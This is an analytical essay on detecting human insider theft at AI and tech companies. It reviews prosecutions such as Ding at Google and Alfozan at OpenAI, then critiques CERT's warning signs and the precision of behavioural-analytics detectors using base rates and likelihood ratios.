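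Google suspended Ding's access to its internal network within an hour of the tip. In the morning he came to the office on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of files from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. Security staff collected his laptop and phone on 4 January and referred the case to the FBI on 5 January. Agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

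Ding was exposed by his public claim to run a company that would rebuild his current employer's system. Hardly any innocent colleague would make such a claim, but even this proved only that he had an undisclosed second job, which his contract prohibited. The claim led investigators to the logs, which proved the copying. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's insider-threat work had been "horrific". That seems too harsh on the first year, when the company was looking for 1,255 files among some two billion events, but it is fair about December.

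A background check at hiring would not have helped, since Ding joined more than a year before his first recorded contact with the recruiter. Under RAND's benchmark of screening every six months, Google would have had perhaps three chances to ask him about outside work between the Rongshu offer and his resignation. Screening would have relied on him to answer truthfully, which he did not do in December, so Google could have had 100 percent screening coverage and still missed him.

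### From 14 convictions to seven

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* records that prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets and cited more than 500 files. As the investigation continued, they raised this in February 2025 to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Each count, whether of theft or espionage, matched one category of secrets.

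At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google and the government were turning breaches of workplace rules into crimes. "You can be a bad employee," his lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury. "That is not a crime." The defense said that Ding had always taken notes, about self-help books as well as chips, and that these notes were for his own use. They portrayed his start-up as a familiar Silicon Valley story, in which an engineer plans a company while still employed at another.

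Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone or opened the files after uploading them. A defence expert who reviewed the 105 documents thought it very implausible that someone could use them to rebuild Google's system. But the evidence against Ding included the fake reference, the borrowed badge, the false statement to Fuller and the slides promising to replicate Google's platform. Prosecutors told the jury that starting a company in China was legal, but that building one on somebody else's technology was not. The jurors convicted Ding on all 14 counts after less than three hours of deliberation.

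Judge Vince Chhabria had doubts about the espionage charges. More than nine months before the trial, he said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. After the verdict, he questioned them about the timing of their evidence. Most of the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023, but the thefts they had argued at trial ended that spring. Chhabria told them it was very hard to conclude that Ding had the intent in April because of what he did in September or October.

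On 20 August 2026, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In January, an FBI official had called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but the convictions on the espionage counts stood for less than seven months.

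Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term but a fine of $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

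Chhabria's point about dates also applies to company inquiries. Once investigators know the outcome, they are likely to read every earlier trip and download as part of a plan. The five months in China look suspicious to someone who knows about the 2023 pitch deck, but in March 2023 they were consistent with a family visit.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder about two days before it was found, according to the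 U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

After the recorder was found, OpenAI could look for the person who had left it in the room. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to use it or to attend meetings there. The charging document also includes a still of a man looking behind the television. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reproduces the still with a caption that names the man as Alfozan and gives the date as 5 October. If the camera recorded it then, he was looking there five days after staff had found the recorder.

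Walking past a conference room is almost no evidence of wrongdoing by itself, because everyone who works on the floor does it. It became useful evidence only because somebody must have planted the recorder. Suppose 300 people could reach that floor and one of them planted it. If cameras show 15 of them, including the culprit, near the room on the relevant days, the chance that each of the 15 did it rises from 1 in 300 to 1 in 15, but 14 of them are still innocent. Looking behind the television days later is much stronger evidence, though a technician or a cleaner might do it too.

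The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors say he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October with his wife and infant son, who left without him. They allege that the Saudi government booked the family's flights. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) also reports allegations that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and son used.

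Investigators also say that Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous audio recorder, listen to it live and encrypt its memory card. Other allegations concern searches with OpenAI's internal tools and, later, Dropbox and photographed documents.

OpenAI could not have used most of this as a warning. It had no access to his private messages or, presumably, his family's travel bookings, and few employees would accept a job that required them to share these. It could have monitored searches on internal tools, but engineers are supposed to search them, so it is more useful to check whether a person looked for things unrelated to their work.

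Monitoring file transfers would not have detected the recorder. Prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). They said many include discussion of what "may be" trade secrets.

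The initial charge was using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, not theft of trade secrets or espionage. Alfozan's lawyer said in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his entire bond, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. Alfozan is to pay half of the bond, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer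 in OpenAI Case* (2026).

Alfozan may still have planted the recorder. A judge deciding on bail considers whether the accused will return to court, and a trial will have to determine guilt. But the official announcement in October had already described the case in terms of national security and foreign threats. An employer that treated spying as established would have gone further than the evidence supported.

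### Levandowski, Apple and xAI

The best-known earlier case also came from Google. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on its self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015 and resigned the next month, according to the lawsuit that Google's sister company Waymo filed in 2017. He founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought. Waymo said a supplier had mistakenly copied it on an e-mail with an attachment showing an Uber circuit board that resembled its own. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets in 2020 and received an 18-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving it.

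Apple's secret car project led to three prosecutions. Xiaolang Zhang returned from paternity leave in April 2018 and said he was resigning to be near his sick mother in China, where he would work for the carmaker Xpeng. His supervisor found him evasive and called security. Investigators then found a sharp rise in his downloads and footage of him removing equipment from the campus during his leave. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 and received 120 days in prison.

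A colleague reported the second engineer, Jizhong Chen, for taking photographs in a work area, and prosecutors charged him in January 2019. Apple identified the third, Weibao Wang, when it reviewed access logs after he left. Wang flew to China in 2018 on the day agents searched his home, and prosecutors announced charges against him in 2023.

Zhang's supervisor was right, but evasiveness about a new employer is common, because people who resign often fear that their boss will argue with them or cut off their access early. Having a sick parent abroad is also common, and most people who mention one are telling the truth.

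Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It alleged that he sold about $7 million of xAI shares and then copied confidential files shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI said it discovered the copying when it reviewed its security logs. These are one party's allegations in a civil case. The share sale is an especially weak warning sign, since employees of a private company tend to sell when they get the chance. OpenAI has made a claim about a worker who returned to Apple, and Apple denies it.

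### How the cases compare

| Person and employer | Status | Signs before exposure | What exposed the person | Innocent colleagues with the same signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ding, Google** | Convicted of theft; espionage convictions overturned; appealing | Personal uploads, long trip to China, mismatched badge and laptop, resignation after denying plans to leave | Tip from outside | Many for uploads or travel; few for the whole combination |
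| **Alfozan, OpenAI** | Charged with interception; pleaded not guilty | Presence near a room he had no authority to use | Staff found a recorder, then checked footage | Many for walking past; very few for looking behind the television |
| **Levandowski, Google** | Convicted on a guilty plea; pardoned | Bulk download, then resignation | Supplier's misdirected e-mail | Some, especially engineers backing up their work |
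| **Zhang, Apple** | Convicted on a guilty plea | Resignation for a competitor, evasive answers | Supervisor's suspicion, then logs and footage | Many for the resignation; few for removing equipment while on leave |
| **Chen, Apple** | Charged | Photographs in a work area | Colleague's report | Some |
| **Wang, Apple** | Charged; left for China | Heavy file access before leaving | Log review after departure | Some, especially people handing over work |
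| **Li, xAI** | Sued | Share sale, alleged copying, resignation | Log review after departure, according to xAI | Many for the share sale and resignation |

The last column is a judgement, because court records describe the accused but not colleagues who did the same things. Resignation, for example, appears in most of these cases, and CERT, the Software Engineering Institute's security division, has found that many thefts take place close to it. If 10 percent of staff in the invented company of 4,000 resigned each year, along with both of its malicious insiders, flagging every resignation would pick out about 400 innocent people and have a precision of 0.5 percent.

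If the company flagged only leavers who had also uploaded files to a personal account, and 5 percent of the innocent leavers had done so, it would flag 20 innocent people and precision would rise to 9 percent. But people who are about to leave have a good reason to save their payslips and photographs. If 30 percent of innocent leavers did so, the company would flag 120 of them and precision would be 1.6 percent. Precision therefore depends on the share of innocent leavers who upload files, which a company could measure from its own logs but could not learn from prosecutions.

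A review of Ding's last 30 days before resigning would have included the upload of 2 December, which Google had already examined. It would have missed all 1,255 documents, because he had finished taking them almost eight months earlier.

In five of the seven cases, a person noticed something first: an informant, a supplier, a supervisor, a colleague or someone who looked behind the television. In the other two, the company reviewed its logs after the employee had left. Activity records were useful in nearly all seven cases once someone had a reason to check them. This is weak evidence for keeping good logs over having software raise more flags.

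Seven prosecutions and lawsuits are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and only three ended in convictions. The cases also span more than a decade and involve cars, chips and a hidden microphone. None was mainly about the theft of a leading model's weights, so they provide almost no direct evidence about which signs would precede such a theft.

The other limit is that the table includes only detected cases, and detection isn't random. Ding promoted himself on stage, and a more discreet thief might have flown to Beijing on 7 January with his case at Google closed. Software may also do better than the table suggests, because a case that ends with an early flag and deleted files is unlikely to reach a court. Ding's case would have ended that way if he had told the truth in Google's inquiry of 8 December.

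Uneven attention from investigators can even make a trait look like a warning sign when it has no link to theft. Suppose that 10 percent of staff have ties to a certain country and steal at the same rate as everyone else, but that investigators are five times as likely to catch a thief who has such ties. People with those ties would then make up about 36 percent of known thieves. A company that compared known thieves with its other staff would find a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 for the tie, when the true figure is 1.

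## Warning signs drawn from CERT's collected cases

The Software Engineering Institute's CERT division has collected thousands of insider cases and turned the patterns in them into models, advice and monitoring rules. Its figures describe known offenders in detail but are much less useful for judging whether a colleague who shows the same signs is a thief.

### How CERT built its collection

CERT began studying insiders in 2001 with the US Secret Service. Its collection began with 150 Secret Service case files on incidents between 1996 and 2002, according to the CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018). *Deriving Candidate Technical Controls and Indicators of Insider Attack* (Hanley, 2011) counted over 400 cases. The total had passed 1,500 by 2018, and the guide's seventh edition (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021)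 drew on more than 3,000. CERT now also studies accidents and workplace violence, so this twentyfold growth doesn't show that theft has increased at the same rate.

Much of the material comes from news sites and blogs, which CERT supplements with court papers where it can. These sources often leave out how the thief took the data. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) notes that its statistics exclude dismissed and settled cases, and that most of the rest went through federal criminal courts.

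Hanley cites a survey in which 72 percent of organisations that had suffered a malicious insider incident dealt with it internally, without involving the police, some because they lacked evidence and others because they couldn't tell who was responsible. Hanley concedes that the insiders in the collection may have been less effective than those who escaped.

CERT sorts most of its cases into three groups, and keeps espionage involving classified information separate. In sabotage, an insider uses computers to harm an organisation or a person. In fraud, the insider alters data for personal gain or steals information for crimes such as identity theft. The third group is theft of intellectual property, which includes trade secrets and source code. Trzeciak and Mundie (2013), in *Overview of the Threat Posed by Insiders to Critical Assets*, summarised the typical offender in each:

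| | Sabotage | Fraud | Theft of intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Former technical staff | Current non-technical staff or their managers | Current technical or sales staff, within 30 days of resigning |
| **Access** | Unauthorised | Authorised | Authorised |
| **When** | Outside working hours | During working hours | During working hours |
| **Where** | Remotely | At work | At work |

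A warning sign that fits one type of insider case can mislead in another. Night-time logins fit a dismissed administrator who wants revenge, but the typical thief of trade secrets works during normal hours and opens files that the job requires.

### The entitled thief and the ambitious leader

Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, studied 48 thefts and divided them into two types.

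The "Entitled Independent" (27 cases) acts mostly alone. In the model, an employee puts time into a product and comes to feel that it belongs to them. The company then refuses a raise, a promotion or a move, and the employee looks for another job. After getting an offer, the employee wants to take the work along. Such people plan little and rarely hide what they are doing, apparently because they see nothing wrong with it. More than a third took the information in case they ever needed it.

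The "Ambitious Leader" (21 cases) steals for a larger plan, such as starting a rival business, and often recruits others. In about half of these cases, the leader had access to only part of the information and had to find a way to get the rest. Recruiting colleagues solves that problem but requires more planning, and the more effort people invest, the harder it becomes for them to back out. One insider sent documents to a foreign company for almost two years before resigning. All 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company fell into this group.

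| | Entitled Independent | Ambitious Leader | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed job dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% | 48% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Practised explicit deception | 22% | 43% | 31% |

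If a sense of ownership drives lone thieves, they should be the group that most often helped make what they took. Moore and colleagues list this among their conclusions, but their own figures in the second row suggest the opposite.

CERT's researchers acknowledged that the two types came out of group discussion, that other groupings are possible, and that the findings "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence" to other cases. The entitlement model would also be hard to use as an indicator at an AI company, because a large share of the research staff have helped build what they can access, and most people have had a request turned down at some point.

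### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a psychologist who worked on the CERT models, also helped to develop a broader account of how an employee becomes dangerous. In 2015, Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, applied it to spies, leakers and a man who shot people at his workplace. The path has four elements:

- **Predispositions** are what a person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric or drinking problem, poor social skills, past rule-breaking or contacts with an adversary.
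- **Stressors** are personal, professional or financial events that put such a person under pressure.
- **Concerning behaviour** is what colleagues can see, from arguments and lateness to security violations.
- **Poor organisational responses** include ignoring the behaviour, investigating it badly and dismissing the person in a way that makes matters worse.

Risk rises as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order. Chelsea Manning, who gave classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010, had experienced bullying and family upheaval before joining the US Army, and later reacted violently to a counselling session about her performance. The Army took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems.

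The case histories are persuasive, but they all concern people already known to have offended. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol, and another in which 80 percent of offenders had already come to their employer's attention. They give no comparable figures for loyal staff. They say that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act, and that the ability to predict who will do so is "not well established". They rely on an unpublished manuscript for the order of events, and list that order among the hypotheses that researchers could still test.

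Some of the predispositions are also very broad. Travel to an area associated with an adversary counts, even for study or a family visit. Shaw and Sellers mention that Ana Montes, an American analyst who spied for Cuba, spent childhood summers with family in Puerto Rico and a year of college in Madrid. Many researchers at an AI company that recruits internationally would have similar histories.

The fourth element is the most useful to an employer because it is the only one the employer controls. Shaw and Sellers describe a dismissed chief information officer who hacked his old company years later and blamed the rude, abrupt way its security staff had treated him. An offender's excuse is weak evidence, but it gives a company another reason to keep early inquiries quiet and polite. CERT has since included the path in its own teaching, for example in *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter,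 2022).

### How the resignation window became a rule

CERT's most specific finding about theft is that most thieves stole within a month of resigning, though the share has changed with the set of cases. Hanley took a figure of 65 percent from an early version of the model that Moore, Cappelli and colleagues built on 35 cases in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*. With 48 cases, the share fell to 56 percent.

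In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) asked how far back a company should look at a departing employee's activity. They excluded 45 of the collection's 93 thefts because the required sequence of events was absent or unrecorded, and another 22 because they lacked exact dates. For each of the remaining 26, they counted the days between the last known theft and the thief's departure. They fitted a curve to these counts and used it to simulate 1,000 more data sets. On average, about 70 percent of last thefts fell within the final 60 days of employment.

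The curve is a geometric distribution, which describes waiting for an event that has the same chance of happening each day, here about 2 percent. The share of last thefts within d days of departure is then:

share = 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^d

For 60 days the curve gives 71 percent, close to the simulated figure. But the curve fitted the 26 cases poorly. If it were correct, data this far from it would occur less than 2 percent of the time. The researchers kept it because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and acknowledged that it could be wrong.

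Every thief in the sample had left their job, because the study included only people who stole before leaving and whose employers found out afterwards. It could not include people who stole for years and stayed, or who were caught while still employed, so the 70 percent does not measure the share of all thieves who are about to leave.

It also counts only the last theft, so Linwei Ding's case would count as a success because of his small upload in December 2023. The researchers accepted this because they assumed that most of the harm comes after the thief leaves and uses the information in a new job. That assumption is reasonable for a product design but less so for model weights, which a buyer could run immediately.

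Hanley shows how the finding became a monitoring rule. In one case, an employee of an electronics firm resigned without mentioning a foreign competitor, then e-mailed it several compressed sets of confidential files before the last day of work. Hanley combined the method from this case with the 30-day window from the model to produce the laboratory query described earlier, which checks leavers' e-mail once administrators have disabled their accounts. Another version watches accounts due to expire, so it can catch a thief who still works there. *The CERT Top 10 List for Winning the Battle Against Insider Threats* (Cappelli, 2012) lists e-mail theft within 30 days of resignation as a pattern that some organisations look for. Osterritter's slides still included the query in 2022.

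According to Hanley, the query cuts the search from millions of messages to a manageable set from "an individual who is likely to steal information". But it doesn't follow that this person is likely to steal. Even if 65 percent of thieves steal around the time they resign, very few of the people who resign may be thieves.

Hanley warned that CERT had not tested its rules on working networks and that the rules might produce many false positives. Two years later, Moore and colleagues knew of no organisation that had tried the departing-staff review. They left it to future research to work out how to tell theft from legitimate work.

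### CERT's warning against monitoring everyone

According to the CERT Insider Threat Center's *Insider Threat Control* (2011), CERT's rules, which it calls technical signatures, generally suit "a particular user or group of users", and applying them to everyone in an organisation would generate many false positives.

The signature in that paper is meant to detect sabotage. It flags anyone who opens a remote connection to another machine, by any of three common methods, between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m. CERT based the signature on 123 sabotage cases. Of the attacks whose time was known, 58 percent took place outside working hours.

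This pattern is weaker than it sounds, because nights and weekends make up 73 percent of the week if the working day runs from eight to five. Attacks spread evenly over the week would fall outside working hours more often than these did. The proper comparison is with how often honest staff connect at such times, and CERT notes that system administrators do so routinely.

Its solution is to start with human resources. The company identifies employees whose behaviour has caused concern, such as those who have broken rules or quarrelled with a supervisor, and then applies the signature only to them. Cappelli similarly describes a rule for privileged users who are "on the HR radar".

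This would cut the number of flags. Suppose that 30 percent of the invented company's 4,000 staff connect at night in a given month. Run on everyone, the signature would flag 1,200 people. Run on 200 people whom human resources had picked out, it would flag only 60, assuming the same share of them connect at night. But the narrower search would miss any thief who gets on well with the boss. Its results would also depend heavily on who reports whom, because an employee with a hostile manager is more likely to be on the list.

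### What a collection of offenders leaves out

The sixth edition of the *Common Sense Guide* contains 21 recommended practices that, according to the CERT National Insider Threat Center, would have prevented or detected the attacks in its collection. A practice can meet that standard and still flag thousands of innocent people, because the standard considers only attacks.

A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of thieves who show it divided by the share of innocent colleagues who do. If both shares are 70 percent, the ratio is 1 and the sign doesn't help distinguish the two groups, however often it appears in court files. CERT's case collection can supply only the share of thieves who show a sign.

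For departures, a company can find the share of innocent people in its own staff records. Suppose that 600 of the 4,000 people in the invented company leave each year, counting dismissals and expired contracts as well as resignations. Suppose also that 70 percent of thefts happen near a departure. This is a generous reading of CERT's figure, since it treats thieves who stay as if the study had counted them. With two thieves a year, the numbers are:

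| | Leave this year | Stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thieves** | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| **Innocent people** | 598.6 | 3,399.4 | 3,998 |
| **Total** | 600 | 3,400 | 4,000 |

About 15 percent of innocent staff leave (598.6 ÷ 3,998), so the likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 15, or 4.7. A leaver is therefore about five times as likely to be a thief as the average employee. But only 0.05 percent of all employees are thieves, so the chance that a particular leaver is one is 1.4 ÷ 600, or about 0.23 percent. If only 35 percent of thefts happened near a departure, instead of 70 percent, the chance would be 0.12 percent.

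The finding still helps the company decide where to look. If it reviewed the logs of the 600 leavers, it would expect to cover 1.4 thieves, compared with 0.3 among 600 people chosen at random. With a 60-day window, about 100 people would be under review at any time, which a small team could manage. Under the earlier thresholds for a moderate benefit, a 0.23 percent chance that a leaver is a thief justifies a quiet check of tickets and logs, but nothing that the leaver or a future employer would notice.

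### Stress, debt, odd hours and disgruntlement

Other familiar signs predict theft less well than resignation does. The FBI's *Insider Threat Brochure* lists disgruntlement, odd hours and unexplained affluence, and Shaw and Sellers add stress and money troubles. CERT's studies did not measure how common these signs are among innocent staff, so every figure in the third column below is an assumption, as is the 10 percent for debt. The last column uses the same base rate of two thieves in 4,000.

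| Sign | Share of offenders | Assumed share of innocent staff | Likelihood ratio | Chance that someone with the sign is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressful event at work | 92% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.08% |
| Debt | 10% | 5% | 2 | 0.10% |
| Remote access at odd hours | 22% | 30% | 0.7 | 0.04% |
| Disgruntlement | 23% | 20% | 1.2 | 0.06% |

The figure for stress comes from a study that Shaw and Sellers cite, in which 92 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before giving secrets to a foreign government. But a poor performance review or trouble with a colleague would count, and few people work for several years without either.

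Debt has motivated some spies, and Shaw and Sellers name four. Gardner and colleagues recorded emerging financial problems in only 33 of the 3,000 incidents in their collection, though court files may not mention a thief's debts. Even if both thieves in the invented company were in debt and only 10 percent of honest staff were, an indebted employee would have just a 0.5 percent chance of being a thief.

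Working odd hours may be evidence against theft. Hanley reports that in a sample of 50 thefts of intellectual property, 32 involved taking data over the network, and roughly a third of those involved remote access after business hours. That is about 11 in 50, or 22 percent. If 30 percent of innocent engineers log in at night, perhaps to check on a training run, then a late login is slight evidence against theft. If only 10 percent do, thieves are 2.2 times as likely as innocent engineers to log in late. A company should therefore measure how often its own staff log in at night before it treats late logins as a warning sign.

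Disgruntlement is a poor guide to theft because most thieves in CERT's study did not show it. Only 10 percent of the ambitious leaders did, so if 20 percent of innocent employees are disgruntled, these thieves were half as likely to be disgruntled as innocent employees. *The prince of insiders*, a study of people who stole intellectual property, also found that they may come across as charming, star employees. Sabotage seems different, since the CERT Insider Threat Center reports that almost all saboteurs had behaved in ways that caused concern beforehand. A company worried about someone corrupting its training data therefore has more reason to take open anger seriously than one worried about theft.

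### Could combinations and sequences do better?

Few people at CERT would defend any of these signs on its own. Hanley wanted a tool that weighs technical and behavioural signs together and considers their order, and *The prince of insiders* argues for looking at sequences of events instead of single anomalies. The likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply, as they do with an independent second check.

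Even several weak signs together leave the probability of theft low. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, an employee who is leaving, stressed, in debt, online at night and disgruntled has a combined ratio of about 12, and so a 0.6 percent chance of being a thief. For an even chance, the combined ratio would have to be about 2,000. Only a combination that innocent people almost never show, such as giving notice and then sending compressed design files to a competitor, could have a ratio that high.

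Real signs also come in clusters. Someone who loses a promotion may well become disgruntled and then resign. If three signs each applied to 20 percent of innocent staff and were independent, 0.8 percent, or 32 people, would have all three. If instead half of the people with the first sign went on to show the other two, 400 people would have all three.

The order of events could add information, depending on how often innocent people follow the same order as thieves. Three events can happen in six orders. If thieves always followed one of them and innocent people followed all six equally often, seeing that order would multiply the likelihood ratio by six. But the critical path runs from stress to visible unhappiness, which is also how an honest employee comes to leave a bad job. If half of innocent people with the same three events had them in that order, the ratio would only double. *The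 prince of insiders* found several complex pathways to theft, so a rule based on only one will also miss thieves who take another.

Showing that a combination of signs works would require a comparison group. For each known thief, researchers could pick several colleagues who did the same job at the same company in the same months, and record the same signs for all of them. The people recording the signs should not know who the thief was, because hindsight could bias them. The researchers would then finalize the rule before testing it on new people, and count everyone it flagged.

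A company could get a good estimate of the false-positive rate of CERT's e-mail query without catching any insiders. It would run the query on the employees who left last year and count how many it lists.

Finding enough thieves is much harder. A company of 4,000 with two thieves a year would need 25 years to observe 50, even if it detected every one. Moore and colleagues wrote in 2011 that low base rates would always make forward-looking studies difficult, and their 2013 paper added that a trial inside a company might lead to false accusations. CERT's synthetic test data avoid both problems, but the innocent people in the data are also invented.

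## How well detection software performs in tests

CERT drew its warning signs from studies of known thieves, whereas behavioural analytics software starts from what staff normally do. Researchers have tested it on invented workplaces, on real logs with fictional thieves added, and on volunteers at Google. The published scores are highest in the least realistic tests.

### From logs to a ranked list

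The software collects records of logins, file accesses, e-mails, print jobs and web requests, and assigns each one to a person. It then reduces each person's day to a row of numbers called features. PRODIGAL, a research system funded by the US Defense Department, computed more than 100 features, including the number of attachments sent, the number of workstations used and the share of file activity that involved removable drives (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*).

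A feature means little without something to compare it with. The personal baseline is what the same employee did in earlier weeks, and the peer baseline is what colleagues in the same team or role did. A simple score for one feature averages the two comparisons:

score = ½ × (x − own mean) ÷ own deviation + ½ × (x − peer mean) ÷ peer deviation

Here x is today's value, and each deviation is a standard deviation. For the engineer in the earlier example, who read 25 gigabytes instead of the usual 5, the personal part is 10. If the team averaged 5 gigabytes today with a standard deviation of 4, the peer part is 5 and the score is 7.5. If the whole team is moving to a new cluster and averaged 21 gigabytes with the same standard deviation, the peer part is 1 and the score falls to 5.5.

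The software combines each person's scores for all features, ranks everyone by the result, and flags as many people as the analysts can review. If they can review ten people a day, it flags the top ten.

Real systems use many variations on this. Senator and colleagues got their best results from percentiles, which show where a given day ranks among all of a person's days. A percentile doesn't depend on how extreme the most extreme days were.

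A drawback of ranking is that it always produces ten names, even on days when nobody steals anything. Suppose the two thieves in the invented company of 4,000 are each active on five days a year. Over 250 working days the analysts carry out 2,500 reviews, and at most ten of them can catch a thief on an active day. Even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 0.4 percent. The company could also require a minimum score, but somebody would have to choose it.

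### CERT's invented employees

The standard test data come from CERT and describe fictional employees. Glasser and Lindauer explained in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) that a program generated about 500 days of logs for these employees, who had managers, friends, interests, personalities and changing levels of job satisfaction. The team then added thefts and other incidents developed with counter-intelligence experts. In one incident, an employee whose group has had layoffs grows angry, becomes less punctual and uploads documents to Dropbox.

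CERT has released several versions of its dataset. Version r4.2, which has been used to test many detectors, covers 1,000 users over 17 months and contains 32.8 million events, 7,323 of them malicious, according to *MambaITD* (2025), a paper on one such detector. Version r5.2 has 2,000 users and 79.9 million events, 10,328 of them malicious. The 70 insiders in r4.2 make up 7 percent of the workforce, which is 140 times the base rate assumed for the invented company. Version r6.2 has only five insiders.

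Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged that their settings for how people behave were "largely ad hoc", because they had no comparable real logs to copy. The data turned out much cleaner than the real logs that researchers used later. Glasser and Lindauer also warned that such data can show whether software finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those users are more likely to be thieves. In the Dropbox story, for example, the programmers made unhappiness lead to lateness and theft.

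The data are also dated. *OrgForge-IT* notes that they contain no chat threads, work tickets or descriptions of code changes, which an analyst would check to see whether an engineer had a reason to copy something.

### Fictional thieves in real logs

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a more realistic test in its ADAMS programme (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales). An unnamed organisation supplied anonymised records of about 5,500 employees, who each generated about 1,000 actions a day. Every month, a red team (specialists who play the attacker) led by CERT added fictional insiders' activity to the records of suitable employees. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, describe scripting these cases as episodes of a fictional crime series. The PRODIGAL team saw the answers only after submitting its rankings.

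In September 2012 the red team planted 98 malicious person-days, meaning one person's activity on one day. Two of PRODIGAL's detectors performed as follows:

| Detector | AUC | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General anomaly detector** | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| **Detector for a ringleader stealing secrets** | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious day ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The general detector has a far higher AUC, but a team with time for 500 reviews that month would have found only three planted days with it (0.6 percent precision), compared with 43 using the ringleader detector (8.6 percent).

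AUC can mislead because it gives equal weight to the whole ranking, while analysts see only the top. In October the general detector reached an AUC of 0.979, which means the average malicious day ranked below only 2.1 percent of innocent days. But the month had about 150,000 person-days, so about 3,150 innocent days ranked above the average malicious one. The detector's top 50 contained two planted malicious days, and its top 500 contained five.

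However, an analyst may need only one good lead. Goldberg, Young and colleagues report in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* that the October cases involved two groups of three conspirators, and that the best detector ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th. A team working down the list would have checked twelve other days before reaching the first conspirator. The team might then have found the other conspirators through their contacts with that person.

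The ringleader detector did well partly because the red team had chosen a similar plot. Goldberg and colleagues later covered 16 months and 28 plots, and found that a combination of detectors, with an average AUC of 0.85, generally beat those designed for particular crimes. The best single detector changed from month to month, so if a paper reports only the best one, no company could have known in advance to choose it.

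None of these figures is the precision a real employer would see. The researchers treated all genuine activity as innocent, so catching a real thief among the 5,500 employees would have counted as a false positive.

### Fifteen volunteers at Google

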